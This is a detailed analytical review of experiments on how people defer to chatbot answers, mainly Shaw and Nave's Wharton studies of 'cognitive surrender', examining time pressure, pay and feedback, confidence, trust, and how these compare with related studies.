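Shaw and Nave list several limits. A controlled experiment isolates the effect of the chatbot's answers, but a cubicle lacks the social and practical setting of everyday AI use. They suggest field studies of financial apps, online health platforms and shopping recommendations. They tested only one kind of task, and each person used the chatbot in a single session. People who use an AI for months may come to trust it more, or learn where it tends to fail. Shaw told Dolan that the experiments demonstrate the effect cleanly but do not fully show how people use AI "in the wild".

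Participants in the first experiment also had little at stake. The researchers did not pay for correct answers until the third experiment, so these participants had less reason to put effort into checking than someone choosing a mortgage would.

No independent team seems to have published a direct replication yet. Shaw and Nave ran a small online version of the first experiment with 81 people to test whether the results held outside the laboratory. They left the online data out of the first experiment's results but included them in the pooled analysis. Their second and third experiments also repeat the basic design.

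*Before You Think* (Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) critiques the Wharton study and defends a rival account of AI, System 0, which Chiriatti helped to develop before System 3 was proposed. The paper calls the Wharton findings important and the evidence for surrender rigorous, but objects that people increasingly encounter AI without deciding to consult a chatbot. Google's AI Overviews, for example, appear above the search results whether or not anyone asked for them.

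This objection applies to the 80 percent figure, which covers only people who chose to ask the AI. When an AI answer appears unasked, people who wouldn't have opened the chat window also see it. They may be harder to persuade, which would lower the follow rate. But more people would see each wrong answer, so the total number misled could still rise. We can't tell from the first experiment which effect is larger.

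Ganapini and colleagues also argue that "surrender" is a new name for ordinary deference. They think the results would very probably be the same if a confident human adviser gave the answers instead of a chatbot. The Wharton experiments had no such adviser, so they can't show whether this is true.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, compared AI and human advisers in one of four preregistered experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again. The adviser was usually an AI model told to argue for a particular answer, whether true or false. In the fourth experiment, some people had another participant as their adviser instead. Participants went along with AI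 advisers 83% of the time and with human ones 65% of the time.

The 65% figure gives the critics some support, since a fellow participant with no special authority still persuaded people most of the time. But replacing the chatbot with a person lowered the figure by 18 points. The AI's advantage may have come from better arguments, people's trust in AI, or both. Ganapini and colleagues could also reply that they had in mind a confident doctor or colleague, not an ordinary participant.

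The study by Jones and colleagues avoids one weakness of the Wharton design. Participants committed to an answer before hearing any advice, so the researchers could see who abandoned a correct one. In the first of the four experiments, the last question for each of the 123 students was one they had been unsure about, and the AI always argued against their original answer. Students who had been right switched to the wrong answer 82% of the time.

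That figure, like the Wharton one, needs a baseline. The students' average confidence on these last questions was only 21%, so many were close to guessing. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. The AI also argued its case over several messages, and participants couldn't decline to talk to it. Even so, the result points in the same direction as the estimate from the Wharton data, which is that wrong AI replies made people miss more than half of the questions they would otherwise have got right.

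The five conversations also offer a first look at repeated use. When participants never learned the correct answers, an AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right did so 38% of the time. Participants evidently didn't recognize from the arguments alone that the first AI was wrong. When Jones and colleagues showed them the correct answer after each conversation, the pattern reversed, and the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for the one that was always right.

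## The second and third experiments: time pressure, and pay with feedback

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit made participants less accurate but did not clearly make them follow the chatbot more. In the third, pay and feedback raised the rate at which participants overrode the chatbot's wrong answers from 20.0% to 42.3%. But participants also got much better at the puzzles on their own, and a faulty chatbot still reduced their accuracy by at least as much as before.

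In both experiments, every participant could use a chatbot on six of the seven puzzles and had to solve one, placed at random, without it. The average score on this "probe" puzzle shows how well people did unaided, since neither experiment had a separate group without a chatbot. It is a rougher baseline than the first experiment's, because each person contributes one answer instead of seven and may already have used the chatbot on earlier puzzles.

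### Thirty seconds per puzzle

Psychologists have long used time limits to suppress slow thinking. Shaw and Nave expected a limit to push people toward the chatbot, since people would have less time to work things out or to doubt what they read. They recruited 485 people, 138 through a university laboratory and 347 through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. They gave 228 participants, chosen at random, a 30-second countdown on each puzzle and let the other 257 take as long as they liked. If the time ran out, the answer counted as wrong.

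| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the probe puzzle (no chatbot) | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct on puzzles with a chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Opened the chatbot when available | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed it when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The time limit lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points without the chatbot and 13 with it available. Participants under the time limit opened the chatbot slightly less often. They also followed its wrong answers at a rate 2.3 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Shaw and Nave also tested whether the limit made people worse at telling good advice from bad, and found no reliable evidence that it did.

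Accuracy could fall even if participants didn't follow the chatbot more often, because they left it closed on about half the puzzles. On those puzzles, they had half a minute to read the problem, notice that the obvious answer was wrong and find a better one. Shaw and Nave divided participants into 170 "Independents", who opened the chatbot at most once, and 315 "AI-Users", who opened it at least twice. Independents got 51.5% right without the time limit and 34.0% with it, a drop similar to the one on the probe puzzle. The limit also hurt people who opened the chatbot but didn't accept its answer, since they had even less time to find their own.

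Whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong made little difference to Independents, who rarely saw what it wrote, but a large difference to AI-Users. Without the time limit, AI-Users got 80.0% right on accurate trials and 20.4% on faulty ones. With the limit, they got 71.3% and 12.1%. This difference between the groups doesn't show that Independents are better at resisting bad advice, because most of them never looked at the chatbot's answers.

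Shaw and Nave conclude that a correct chatbot "buffered" the effect of time pressure. In one sense it clearly did, because AI-Users who had 30 seconds and a correct chatbot did far better than people who worked alone with unlimited time. It is less clear that the chatbot reduced the effect of the limit itself. The limit lowered AI-Users' scores by only 8.7 points when the chatbot was right, but their own behavior during the experiment had put them in that group. When Shaw and Nave pooled their data and counted everyone, the limit lowered scores by 13.5 points both when the chatbot was right and when people had no chatbot.

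Pillay (2026), in *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?*, describes a study from the universities of Chicago and Toronto that used a longer task, in which people analysed documents and built an argument. Having AI from the start helped people who were short of time, but it made the work worse when people had enough time, partly because they remembered less and stuck to the AI's first framing of the problem.

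Other researchers have found that people rely on tools more when they are hurried. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of reliance on AI in programming, calls this evidence robust enough to test the measure against. If the measure works, people given one hour for a coding task should score higher than people given four. In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 participants gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant rise.

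The Wharton participants may have differed because consulting the chatbot took time. They had to open the window, type or paste a question, wait for the reply and read it, all within the same 30 seconds.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on AI support in medical emergencies, offers another possible explanation. It reviews earlier experiments which suggest that people under time pressure stay with whatever came first. They kept the AI's recommendation if they saw it first, but if they had already made a decision, they were more likely to switch to the AI's advice when they had more time. In the Wharton puzzles, the tempting wrong answer usually comes to mind before anyone can open a chat window. A hurried participant who stuck with it would disagree with the chatbot when it was right and agree when it was wrong. The follow rates fit this account, falling by 13 points on accurate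 trials and hardly at all on faulty ones, but the difference between those drops could be due to chance.

### Paying for right answers

For the third experiment, Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people through Prolific. About half earned $0.20 for each right answer, plus an entry in a $20 lottery, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. The rest got no bonus or feedback.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
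|---|---|---|
| Correct on the probe puzzle (no chatbot) | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct on accurate trials | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct on faulty trials | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Overrode it when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |

Participants who received pay and feedback did better on every measure. They also followed the chatbot's right answers slightly more often, so they had not simply become suspicious of it. Wharton Executive Education calls this the "more optimistic finding" in the data.

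It looks less optimistic next to the first line of the table. Without pay or feedback, participants got 42.4% right alone and 30.7% right on faulty trials, a shortfall of 11.7 points. With pay and feedback, the figures were 64.2% and 45.5%, a shortfall of 18.7 points. The increase could be due to chance, because each person solved only one puzzle unaided, but there is no sign that the shortfall shrank. Compared with working alone, the faulty chatbot reduced participants' right answers by 28% without pay and feedback and by 29% with them.

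Chatbot users who had pay and feedback should be compared with people who had the same incentives and no chatbot. They got 45.5% right on faulty trials, slightly more than the 42.4% that unpaid people got alone, so comparing them with the unpaid group would wrongly suggest that the incentives cancelled the damage. In Marketplace's radio interview *Are humans losing the ability to think for themselves?* (2026), Shaw said that people overrode the chatbot more often when the stakes were higher, but not enough to match people without AI.

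Better puzzle-solving could explain why overrides doubled without reducing the damage. Participants without pay or feedback got 57.6% of the probe puzzles wrong, and those with both got 35.8% wrong, a fall of 21.8 points. Their follow rate on faulty trials fell by almost the same amount, 22.3 points, from 80.0% to 57.7%. Since the planted answer was also the usual mistake, anyone who makes fewer mistakes will agree with it less often. The whole decline in following could therefore come from better puzzle-solving, even if the chatbot influenced people as much as before.

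This comparison is approximate because the probe includes people who hardly ever opened the chatbot, and not every mistake on it was the tempting one. Still, it suggests that pay and feedback got people to think harder about the puzzles but gave them little extra protection against wrong replies. Nave told Wharton Executive Education that a good AI system "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong," but wrong replies still did harm even when people had pay and feedback.

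Participants rejected more than two in five of the chatbot's wrong answers once they were offered pay and given feedback, and nobody had warned them about the chatbot or taught them to check it. So Teddy Downey, who hosted The Capitol Forum's call with the researchers, went too far when he took the paper to mean that surrender was inevitable and that the researchers had looked for a way around it and failed.

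### Was it the money or the feedback?

The experiment can't separate the effect of pay from the effect of feedback, because the same people got both. To separate them, Shaw and Nave would have needed four groups: one with only pay, one with only feedback, one with both and one with neither.

Feedback motivated people, and it also showed them that the chatbot made mistakes. Participants who copied a wrong answer from it found out immediately. Since the chatbot was wrong about half the time, someone who consulted it three times had about a seven in eight chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

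Feedback also taught people about the puzzles. Someone who typed the obvious answer and saw it marked wrong had good reason to read the next puzzle more carefully, whether or not they had a chatbot. This may explain part of the 22-point rise on the probe, which had nothing to do with trusting AI.

Other studies suggest that feedback probably explains part of the effect. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, showing people the correct answers was enough to make them much warier of an AI that was always wrong. The evidence for higher stakes is weaker. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found no significant change in how appropriately people relied on AI when more depended on their decisions. If anything, they deferred to wrong advice more often, even though they took longer to decide.

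The order of the puzzles could help to separate the effects of money and feedback. Money should make people more careful from the start, so frequent overriding of the chatbot on the first puzzle would point to the money. Feedback can work only after participants have received some, so a sharp rise in overriding after they first saw the chatbot fail would point to the feedback.

The answer also affects how the result can be used outside a laboratory. People often have plenty at stake when they ask a chatbot about a contract or a rash, but they seldom learn within seconds whether it was right. If the improvement in the experiment came mostly from feedback, wanting to avoid a serious mistake may not protect people nearly as well.

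### Pooling the three experiments

Shaw and Nave combined all their data, including the small online version of the first experiment, into one analysis of 9,593 trials by 1,372 people. It produced an odds ratio of 16.07 between accurate and faulty trials, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.50 to 22.46. Cohen's *h* for the gap was 0.83, 0.86 and 0.78 in the three experiments, around or above the usual threshold for a large effect.

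The odds ratio was 15.50 in ordinary conditions, 14.28 under time pressure and 11.05 with pay and feedback. Shaw told The Capitol Forum that the conditions shifted the baseline, but "the presence of AI really dictated performance in both cases still."

The consistency is real, but the measure is blunt. In the third experiment, the gap between accurate and faulty trials was 37.8 points without pay and feedback and 35.5 with them. The raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 5 in both groups. Shaw and Nave's main measure of surrender barely changed, even though the override rate doubled, because people with incentives did better on both faulty and accurate trials. Because the measure counts accepting good advice toward surrender, it can't show much improvement when people become more discerning.

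Shaw and Nave also report what they call a dose-response relationship. The more often participants used the chatbot, the more their accuracy rose on trials where it was right and fell on trials where it was wrong. In medicine, such a relationship is good evidence of cause and effect when researchers assign the doses, but here participants chose how often to use the chatbot. Some of the pattern is also nearly automatic, because the chatbot could affect all six answers from someone who opened it on every puzzle and none from someone who never did.

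### Sorting answers into surrender and offloading

Shaw and Nave also used the pooled analysis for their most direct attempt to count cognitive surrender. They took the trials in which participants consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, then sorted them by the participant's final answer. The chatbot's answer counted as surrender, the right answer as offloading, and any other answer as a failed override.

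| | All trials | Ordinary conditions | Time pressure | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrender | 73.2% | about 76% | about 80% | 57.9% |
| Offloading | 19.7% | about 18% | 6.2% | 37.1% |
| Failed override | 7.1% | about 6% | 13.8% | about 5% |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from the others and from the changes that Shaw and Nave report, since the three shares must add up to 100%.

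Shaw and Nave write that time pressure increased surrender, with an odds ratio of 3.19, but that ratio compares surrender only with offloading, which means correctly overriding the chatbot. The table shows about 4.2 surrenders for every correct override in ordinary conditions (76 ÷ 18) and about 12.9 under time pressure (80 ÷ 6.2), roughly three times as many. Most of that change came from correct overrides, which fell by two thirds because people who rejected the chatbot's answer more often ended up with another wrong one. Surrender itself rose by about 4 points. The odds ratio is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88.

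Even the 4-point rise is doubtful, because the published numbers aren't quite consistent. By the sorting, surrender under time pressure was about 80%, but the follow rate for the same group was 72.3%. The follow rates from the second experiment may be too low. Following the chatbot on an accurate trial means answering correctly, so a follow rate of 67.4% means that hurried participants got 67.4% of accurate trials right when they consulted it. Yet AI-Users got 71.3% right across all accurate trials, including those on which they didn't open the chatbot and presumably did much worse. Depending on which figures one uses, time pressure made participants either slightly more or slightly less likely to follow wrong answers.

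Dolan accurately reported for PsyPost that the time limit reduced accuracy and that reliance on the chatbot stayed strong. In its summary of the Marketplace interview, a podcast site wrote that time pressure and financial incentives both increase cognitive surrender. It was wrong about incentives, which reduced cognitive surrender, as Shaw said in the interview.

A more basic weakness of the sorting rule is that it infers how people thought from what they typed. In the puzzle about the mug and the spoon, the right answer is 10 cents and the tempting one is 20. One participant might paste the puzzle into the chat and copy "20 cents". Another might spend two minutes on the algebra, make a slip, get 20 cents and open the chat to check, where the chatbot confirms the mistake. A third might read the chatbot's explanation line by line and find it convincing. The rule counts all three as surrender,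 but only the first fits Shaw and Nave's definition, which requires that the person not deliberate. Many participants could resemble the second, since the planted answer is a common mistake even without a chatbot.

The rule can err in the other direction too. A participant who opens the chat out of curiosity may type "10 cents" from memory, having seen a similar puzzle before. The rule counts this as offloading, although the participant neither reasoned nor handed anything over. And because the rule applies only when the chatbot is wrong, it can't be used to estimate how often people accept right answers without thinking, which is also surrender by Shaw and Nave's definition. The 73.2% is therefore not the share of all AI use that is surrender.

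In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Nave says that the paper offers "a very clear method of measuring cognitive surrender." Because chance decides when the chatbot is wrong, researchers can clearly measure how much its mistakes change people's accuracy, and can test whether a warning or a new interface reduces the damage. But the method doesn't show whether a particular person stopped thinking. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure reliance on AI, makes the same objection to agreement rates in general, because agreement alone doesn't show how the advice influenced the person.

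Researchers can get closer by recording people's own answers first, as Jones and colleagues did in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AIs at once. Participants made 50 predictions and could revise each one after seeing the advice. Where the first answer and the AI's disagreed, the researchers counted how often people kept a correct answer despite wrong advice.

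That design would fix the problem of the participant with the algebra slip, but it would make surrender itself harder to study. Surrender means not producing an answer of your own, and this design makes everyone produce one before seeing the AI's. People who would have pasted the puzzle straight into the chat have to think about it first.

Shaw and Nave could learn more without changing the task by examining response times, which they recorded, and what participants typed into the chat. A participant who answers seconds after the chatbot replies has had little time to check its answer. Someone who pastes in the whole puzzle is probably doing something different from someone who asks, "I got 20 cents, is that right?"

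## Trust in AI and confidence in one's answers

Participants in the Wharton experiments were more confident in their answers when they had a chatbot. Separately, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes. Shaw and Nave did not relate participants' trust to their confidence in the main analyses, so these findings don't show that high trust in AI inflates confidence.

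The evidence is also stronger for the finding about confidence than for the one about trust. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned who had a chatbot, so having one very probably caused the extra confidence. They did not assign participants a level of trust, and they measured it only after the puzzles.

### Did the chatbot make people overconfident?

In the first experiment, participants gave a single confidence rating after all seven puzzles. Ratings averaged 77.0 with the chatbot and 65.3 without it, a difference of about half a standard deviation. In the third experiment, participants rated each answer separately, before any feedback. Their ratings averaged 82.2 on puzzles with a chatbot available and 77.5 on the one puzzle without it.

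Subtracting accuracy from confidence gives a rough measure of overconfidence. Shaw and Nave don't report these gaps, which are calculated here from their published averages.

| | Confidence | Correct answers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no chatbot | 65.3 | 45.8% | 19.5 |
| First experiment, chatbot available | 77.0 | about 51% | about 26 |
| Third experiment, probe puzzle (no chatbot) | 77.5 | 52.7% | about 25 |
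| Third experiment, chatbot available | 82.2 | about 56% | about 26 |

People were overconfident with or without AI. In the first experiment, the chatbot raised confidence by 11.7 points and accuracy by only 5 or 6, so the gap between them widened by about 6 points. Judging by the published standard errors, the true widening could be anywhere from roughly zero to 13 points. In the third experiment the gap barely changed, though that estimate is also rough because each person solved only one puzzle unaided. The experiments are good evidence that a chatbot makes people more confident, but much weaker evidence that it makes them more overconfident.

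The gap between confidence and accuracy also depends on how often the researchers made the chatbot give wrong answers. With a chatbot that was right 96% of the time, participants would be expected to score 69%. If they had still rated their confidence at 77, the gap would have been about 8 points, less than half the gap among people working alone.

A single overall rating can show that one group feels surer than another, but not which answers people feel sure about. A participant who rates their confidence at 77 may be certain of the four puzzles they solved alone and doubtful about the three they took from the chatbot, or the reverse. The rating also isn't a forecast of a score, since someone who chooses 77 may mean "fairly sure" and not "I expect to get five or six out of seven". The gaps of 19.5 and 26 points are therefore less reliable than the difference between them, which depends only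 on both groups using the slider in the same way.

*AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news release from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, describes a study that avoids the slider problem. In two experiments, about 500 people, half of them using AI, worked on logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. After each task they judged how well they had done, and the researchers promised extra money for accurate judgments. The people who used AI still overestimated their performance.

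### Confidence after wrong answers

Shaw and Nave write that using AI raised confidence "even following errors". In the first experiment, the number of faulty trials varied by chance from person to person. Confidence fell by an estimated 1.1 points with each extra faulty trial, but this drop was not statistically reliable (95% confidence interval from a drop of 2.9 points to a rise of 0.6).

That result is consistent with a small drop in confidence, but not with one large enough to match the loss in accuracy. Accuracy was 39.5 points lower on trials where the AI was faulty than on trials where it was accurate, so replacing one accurate trial with a faulty one lowered the expected score on seven puzzles by about 5.6 points. Confidence fell by at most about half as much, which is not very surprising because participants got no feedback.

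In the third experiment, participants solved 74.4% of puzzles when the chatbot was accurate and 37.7% when it was faulty, yet they were about equally confident in their individual answers in both cases. Among puzzles with a chatbot available, an answer given a confidence rating 10 points higher still had 22% greater odds of being right, after adjusting for the type of trial and for pay and feedback. If an answer had a 50% chance of being right, one rated 10 points higher would have about a 55% chance, and one rated 40 points higher about 69%. If participants' ratings had matched their real chances of being right, the odds would have risen by about 50% or more with every 10 points.

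Confidence thus helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones among trials of the same type, but it didn't help to distinguish trials where the chatbot was right from trials where it was wrong. A participant who rejected the chatbot's "20 cents" and worked out "10 cents" might well feel surer than one who copied "20 cents" despite doubts. But someone who copied a wrong answer after reading a plausible explanation could feel just as sure as someone who copied a right one.

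### Where the extra confidence comes from

Osmani writes that participants were "borrowing the model's confidence" and treating it as their own. The chatbot presented its wrong answers confidently, but Shaw and Nave never varied how sure it sounded, so they can't tell whether its tone mattered. To test Osmani's explanation, they would need a second chatbot that gave the same answers hesitantly.

People may instead feel surer because they expect a chatbot to be right, whatever its tone, or because it agrees with them. For example, a participant who had already thought of the tempting answer might take the same answer from a faulty chatbot as confirmation. Shaw and Nave didn't record what people thought before they opened the chat, so their data can't separate these explanations.

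Jones and colleagues recorded people's confidence before and after each conversation. On the last question of their first experiment, where the AI disputed each student's answer, average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The researchers had picked the questions on which students were least confident, so some of those ratings would have risen on a second try anyway, but a rise of 55 points is hard to explain that way. Agreement from the AI can't explain it either, because the AI argued against what the students had said.

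AI advice does not always raise confidence. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the last question for each of the 420 students was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence. The AI always argued for the wrong answer, in a conversation with some students and in a one-line hint to others. Average confidence fell from 95% to 81%, and 29% of the students switched answers. A fluent argument may make unsure people more confident, but contradicting people who are already sure can only lower their confidence.

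The Wharton puzzles fall somewhere in between, because the tempting answer usually feels right. Confidence rose much more in the film-question experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), nearly doubling when people had access to AI.

### Who followed the chatbot

Shaw and Nave measured trust in AI with three questions and need for cognition with five. They also gave a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In the pooled analysis, they tested how well these scores predicted whether people would surrender or offload when they opened a chatbot that gave a wrong answer.

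An increase of one standard deviation in trust was associated with 4.36 times the odds of surrendering rather than correctly overriding the AI (95% confidence interval 2.95 to 6.46). One standard deviation is roughly the distance between an average person and someone who scores higher than 84% of people. If a participant with average trust surrenders four times for every correct override, a similar participant with trust one standard deviation higher would surrender about 17 times. The odds ratios for need for cognition and fluid intelligence were 0.46 and 0.37, so the same increase in either trait would reduce the four surrenders to about 1.8 or 1.5, respectively.

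Participants who trusted AI more opened the chatbot more often in the first experiment. In the pooled data, their scores also differed more between trials where the chatbot was accurate and trials where it was faulty. They lost more when it was wrong and tended to gain more when it was right. The headline of Dolan's article, that high trust leaves people "vulnerable", covers only the losses. If the chatbot had been right nearly all the time, the trusting participants would probably have had the best scores.

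The results for need for cognition are less consistent in the individual experiments than in the pooled analysis. In the first experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking opened the chatbot less and did better on faulty trials, but need for cognition did not reliably predict whether people who opened the chatbot adopted its answers. The second experiment found no reliable link with following the chatbot either. Dolan's statement that people who enjoy effortful thinking recognized and rejected wrong answers more often therefore rests on the pooled analysis.

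In the first experiment, people with higher fluid intelligence were much less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers (odds ratio 0.23). In the second, fluid intelligence did not predict whether people followed the chatbot. These results may be consistent, because the second analysis counted right and wrong answers together. Someone who accepts the right answers and rejects the wrong ones can follow the chatbot about as often as anyone else.

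A bigger problem with calling these traits "resistance" is that people with high fluid intelligence are usually better at such puzzles to begin with, and people who enjoy thinking may be too. Part of the apparent protection is therefore just skill at the puzzles. A fairer test would measure how far a wrong AI answer lowers people's scores below those of similar people working alone, and compare that drop between people with high and low fluid intelligence.

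Jones and colleagues offer some independent support for the role of need for cognition, because they compared each participant's earlier and final answers. Participants who scored high on that questionnaire were the best at resisting persuasion, which helps only when the adviser is wrong.

In the first experiment only, Shaw and Nave also measured how much people disliked leaving questions open. People who disliked it more were more likely to adopt the chatbot's answers (odds ratio 2.11, confidence interval 1.05 to 4.25), but the interval is wide enough that the true link may be very weak. The trait did not predict accuracy or how often people opened the chat.

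### Did the trust come first?

In all three experiments, participants answered the trust questions after finishing the puzzles. By then, someone who had caught the chatbot in two mistakes had good reason to report less trust than someone who had accepted the same mistakes without noticing. People who followed the chatbot more would then report more trust in it, even if everyone had started with the same trust.

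Jones and colleagues show that such ratings can shift within a single session. They randomly assigned each student an adviser that was right on all, half or none of the first four questions, and later asked how likely the student would be to follow its advice in real life. Among students who learned the correct answers as they went, the rating was 4.1 out of 7 for the adviser that got all four right and 2.5 for the one that got none right. Without that feedback, the ratings were 4.5 and 3.9, a difference that could be due to chance.

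This suggests that the problem is worst for the Wharton participants who received pay and feedback, since they learned about every mistake they copied. It may be small in the first two experiments, where people had to find the mistakes themselves. The Wharton questions were also about trust in AI in general, and a few wrong answers may change that less than they would change someone's opinion of one adviser.

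Even if trust did come first, its link to surrender is only a correlation. People who trust AI may also be more tired of the puzzles or less comfortable with arithmetic, and those differences could explain why they followed the chatbot. Researchers could solve the timing problem by asking about trust a week earlier. To show that trust causes surrender, they would also have to change how much people trust AI, for instance by randomly assigning them to see a good or bad record of a chatbot's past answers.

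Jones and colleagues did something close to this by varying how accurate the AI was. When students received feedback, they sided with an AI that was always right in 80% of their first disagreements with it and 95% by the fourth question. With an AI that was always wrong, the rate fell from 56% to 35%. Without feedback, there was no clear trend. People apparently started out willing to defer and became less willing only after seeing evidence against the AI. This supports the idea that trust affects whether people follow an AI, but it concerns trust formed from experience rather than the general attitude that a questionnaire measures.

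In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory when they surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students who trusted generative AI and used it routinely reported reflecting less, feeling less need to understand and thinking less critically in their coursework. Students who were more confident with computers were more prone to this, and those with earlier experience of AI were no less prone. The survey has the same weakness as the Wharton questionnaire, because students who already disliked reflecting on coursework may have turned to AI for that reason. It also relies on students' descriptions of their own habits.

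### A statistical slip in the second experiment

Shaw and Nave also compared trust in AI between two groups in the second experiment. AI-Users averaged 4.44, and Independents, who rarely opened the chatbot, averaged 3.45. The paper gives the test as *t*(2269) = 14.98, where 2269 is the degrees of freedom. For a comparison of two groups of people, that number can't exceed the total number of people minus two, so with 485 participants it should be at most 483.

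The most likely explanation is that the analysis used one row per puzzle and so counted each person's trust score seven times. The extra copies add no information, but they make the average look more precise than it is and inflate the *t* value by a factor of √7, or about 2.6.

Dividing by that factor gives a *t* of about 5.7 for trust, still far beyond what chance would produce. For need for cognition, *t* falls from 6.2 to about 2.3, just past the usual threshold for significance. In another analysis of the same experiment, trust was again clearly linked to being an AI-User (*t* = 5.32), but need for cognition showed only a weak trend (*t* = −1.64). The slip doesn't affect the confidence result from the first experiment, where the degrees of freedom match the number of people.

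### Trust and confidence in the autumn coverage

Several reports in late 2026 linked AI with misplaced trust or confidence, but they drew on research other than the Wharton study. In October, Leong (2026) described memory experiments in *MIT Study Finds AI Distorts Human Memories While Boosting Overconfidence*, an article for the technology site HotHardware. Participants looked at photographs and, after a break, saw either the originals again or versions that AI had subtly altered. Those who saw altered versions were more likely to remember things that had not been in the originals. The headline's "overconfidence" refers to confidence in these false memories. Participants did not ask an AI for answers, so the experiments provide no evidence about cognitive surrender.

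The four experiments by Jones and colleagues, which appeared in November, are new evidence on trust and reliance. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, a paper from the same month by Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), reaches a nearly opposite conclusion about trust. They reanalysed ChatBench, a 2025 experiment in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with help from one of two AI models. They concluded that people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

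Their model treats a decision as adding up evidence. A person has some evidence of their own and the AI has some too, and each can be expressed as odds. Suppose the person's evidence favors answer A by 2 to 1 and the AI's favors answer B by 16 to 1. If the two are independent, the combined odds are 8 to 1 for B. The model puts the evidence on a logarithmic scale:

*combined evidence* = *own evidence* + *β* × *AI's evidence*

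Here *β* stands for trust, and a perfectly rational person would set it to 1. If *β* is a quarter, the AI's odds of 16 to 1 count as only 2 to 1, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. The person is then undecided, although the evidence strongly favors B. Kong and colleagues estimated *β* at 0.285.

The full model also allows for overlap between the clues that a person and an AI use. Someone who treats their agreement as independent confirmation counts the shared clues twice, an error called correlation neglect. A participant who has thought of "20 cents" and feels reassured when the chatbot agrees may be making this error. Kong and colleagues could not measure it precisely in ChatBench because the overlap there was fairly small.

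Antipov (2026), in *Дуракам тоже выдали ИИ*, covered the paper on the Russian site SecurityLab on December 3, under a subheading warning that a smarter AI may be more dangerous to work with. That warning is based on a mathematical model rather than the participants' results. In the model, a stronger AI can reduce a person's accuracy if the person ignores how many of the AI's clues they already have, and that share is greater than 1 − *β*/2. With *β* at 0.285, the threshold is about 86%. In the data Antipov reports, AI help raised accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%.

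Trusting the AI too little also reduced accuracy less than one would expect from "a quarter of the weight." People working with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the model alone. Kong and colleagues estimate that better-calibrated trust would have added about 2.6 percentage points, and almost nothing for people who used the weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. A different weight changes the decision only when the person and the AI disagree and the evidence is close.

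Both studies can be right. ChatBench participants worked with ordinary models, including GPT-4o, that were usually correct. They had also committed to an answer before asking, which may have made them reluctant to change it. The Wharton participants could ask before they had an answer, and their chatbot, also GPT-4o, had been made to answer wrongly half the time. Someone equally willing to defer in both studies could therefore defer too little in ChatBench and too much in the Wharton study.

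## The film-question experiments: why fewer people said "I don't know"

It is sensible to follow advice that is usually right, which is the best reason to doubt that "surrender" is a fair word for copying a chatbot's answer. Shaw and Nave agree that deferring to an AI can be rational. Shaw told Dolan that what matters is whether people know when an AI is helping them think and when it is thinking for them.

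In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues tried to avoid the objection by asking questions that their AI almost always got wrong. People who could consult the AI nearly stopped saying "I don't know". Whether it was unreasonable for them to trust it depends on what they could have known about it.

### When it pays to follow and when to check

Without a chatbot, participants in the first Wharton experiment solved about 46% of the puzzles. Someone with that average who can't tell which of their own answers are right would solve 46 out of 100 puzzles alone, 60 by copying an adviser who is right 60% of the time, and 96 by copying one who is right 96% of the time. Such a person does better by copying any adviser who is right more than 46% of the time. People who know which puzzles they are good at can do better still by keeping their own answers to those and copying the rest.

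Checking the adviser's answers would raise the score further, but it takes time. It pays only if

*cost of checking* < *chance of an error* × *loss from the error* × *chance that the check catches it*

Suppose a wrong answer would cost someone $10, and a half-minute check catches half of all errors. If their time is worth $20 an hour, the check costs about 17 cents. With an AI that is wrong half the time, the check is worth 0.5 × $10 × 0.5 = $2.50, so they should make it. With an AI that is wrong 4% of the time, it is worth 20 cents, which barely covers the cost. At 1% it is worth 5 cents, and they should skip it. But if a wrong answer would cost $1,000, the same check is worth $5 even at 1%.

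As models improve, they make fewer errors, so checking their answers is useful less often. Someone who checks a chatbot less this year than last may simply have noticed that it got better. If the remaining errors are harder to spot, each check is even less likely to catch one, although the errors do as much harm as before.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse a fuller version of this rule. Their imaginary worker can do a task alone, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. The worker's gain from checking is

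(1 − *p*ₐ) × (*V* × *p*_w − *C*_w) × *φ* − *C*ᵥ

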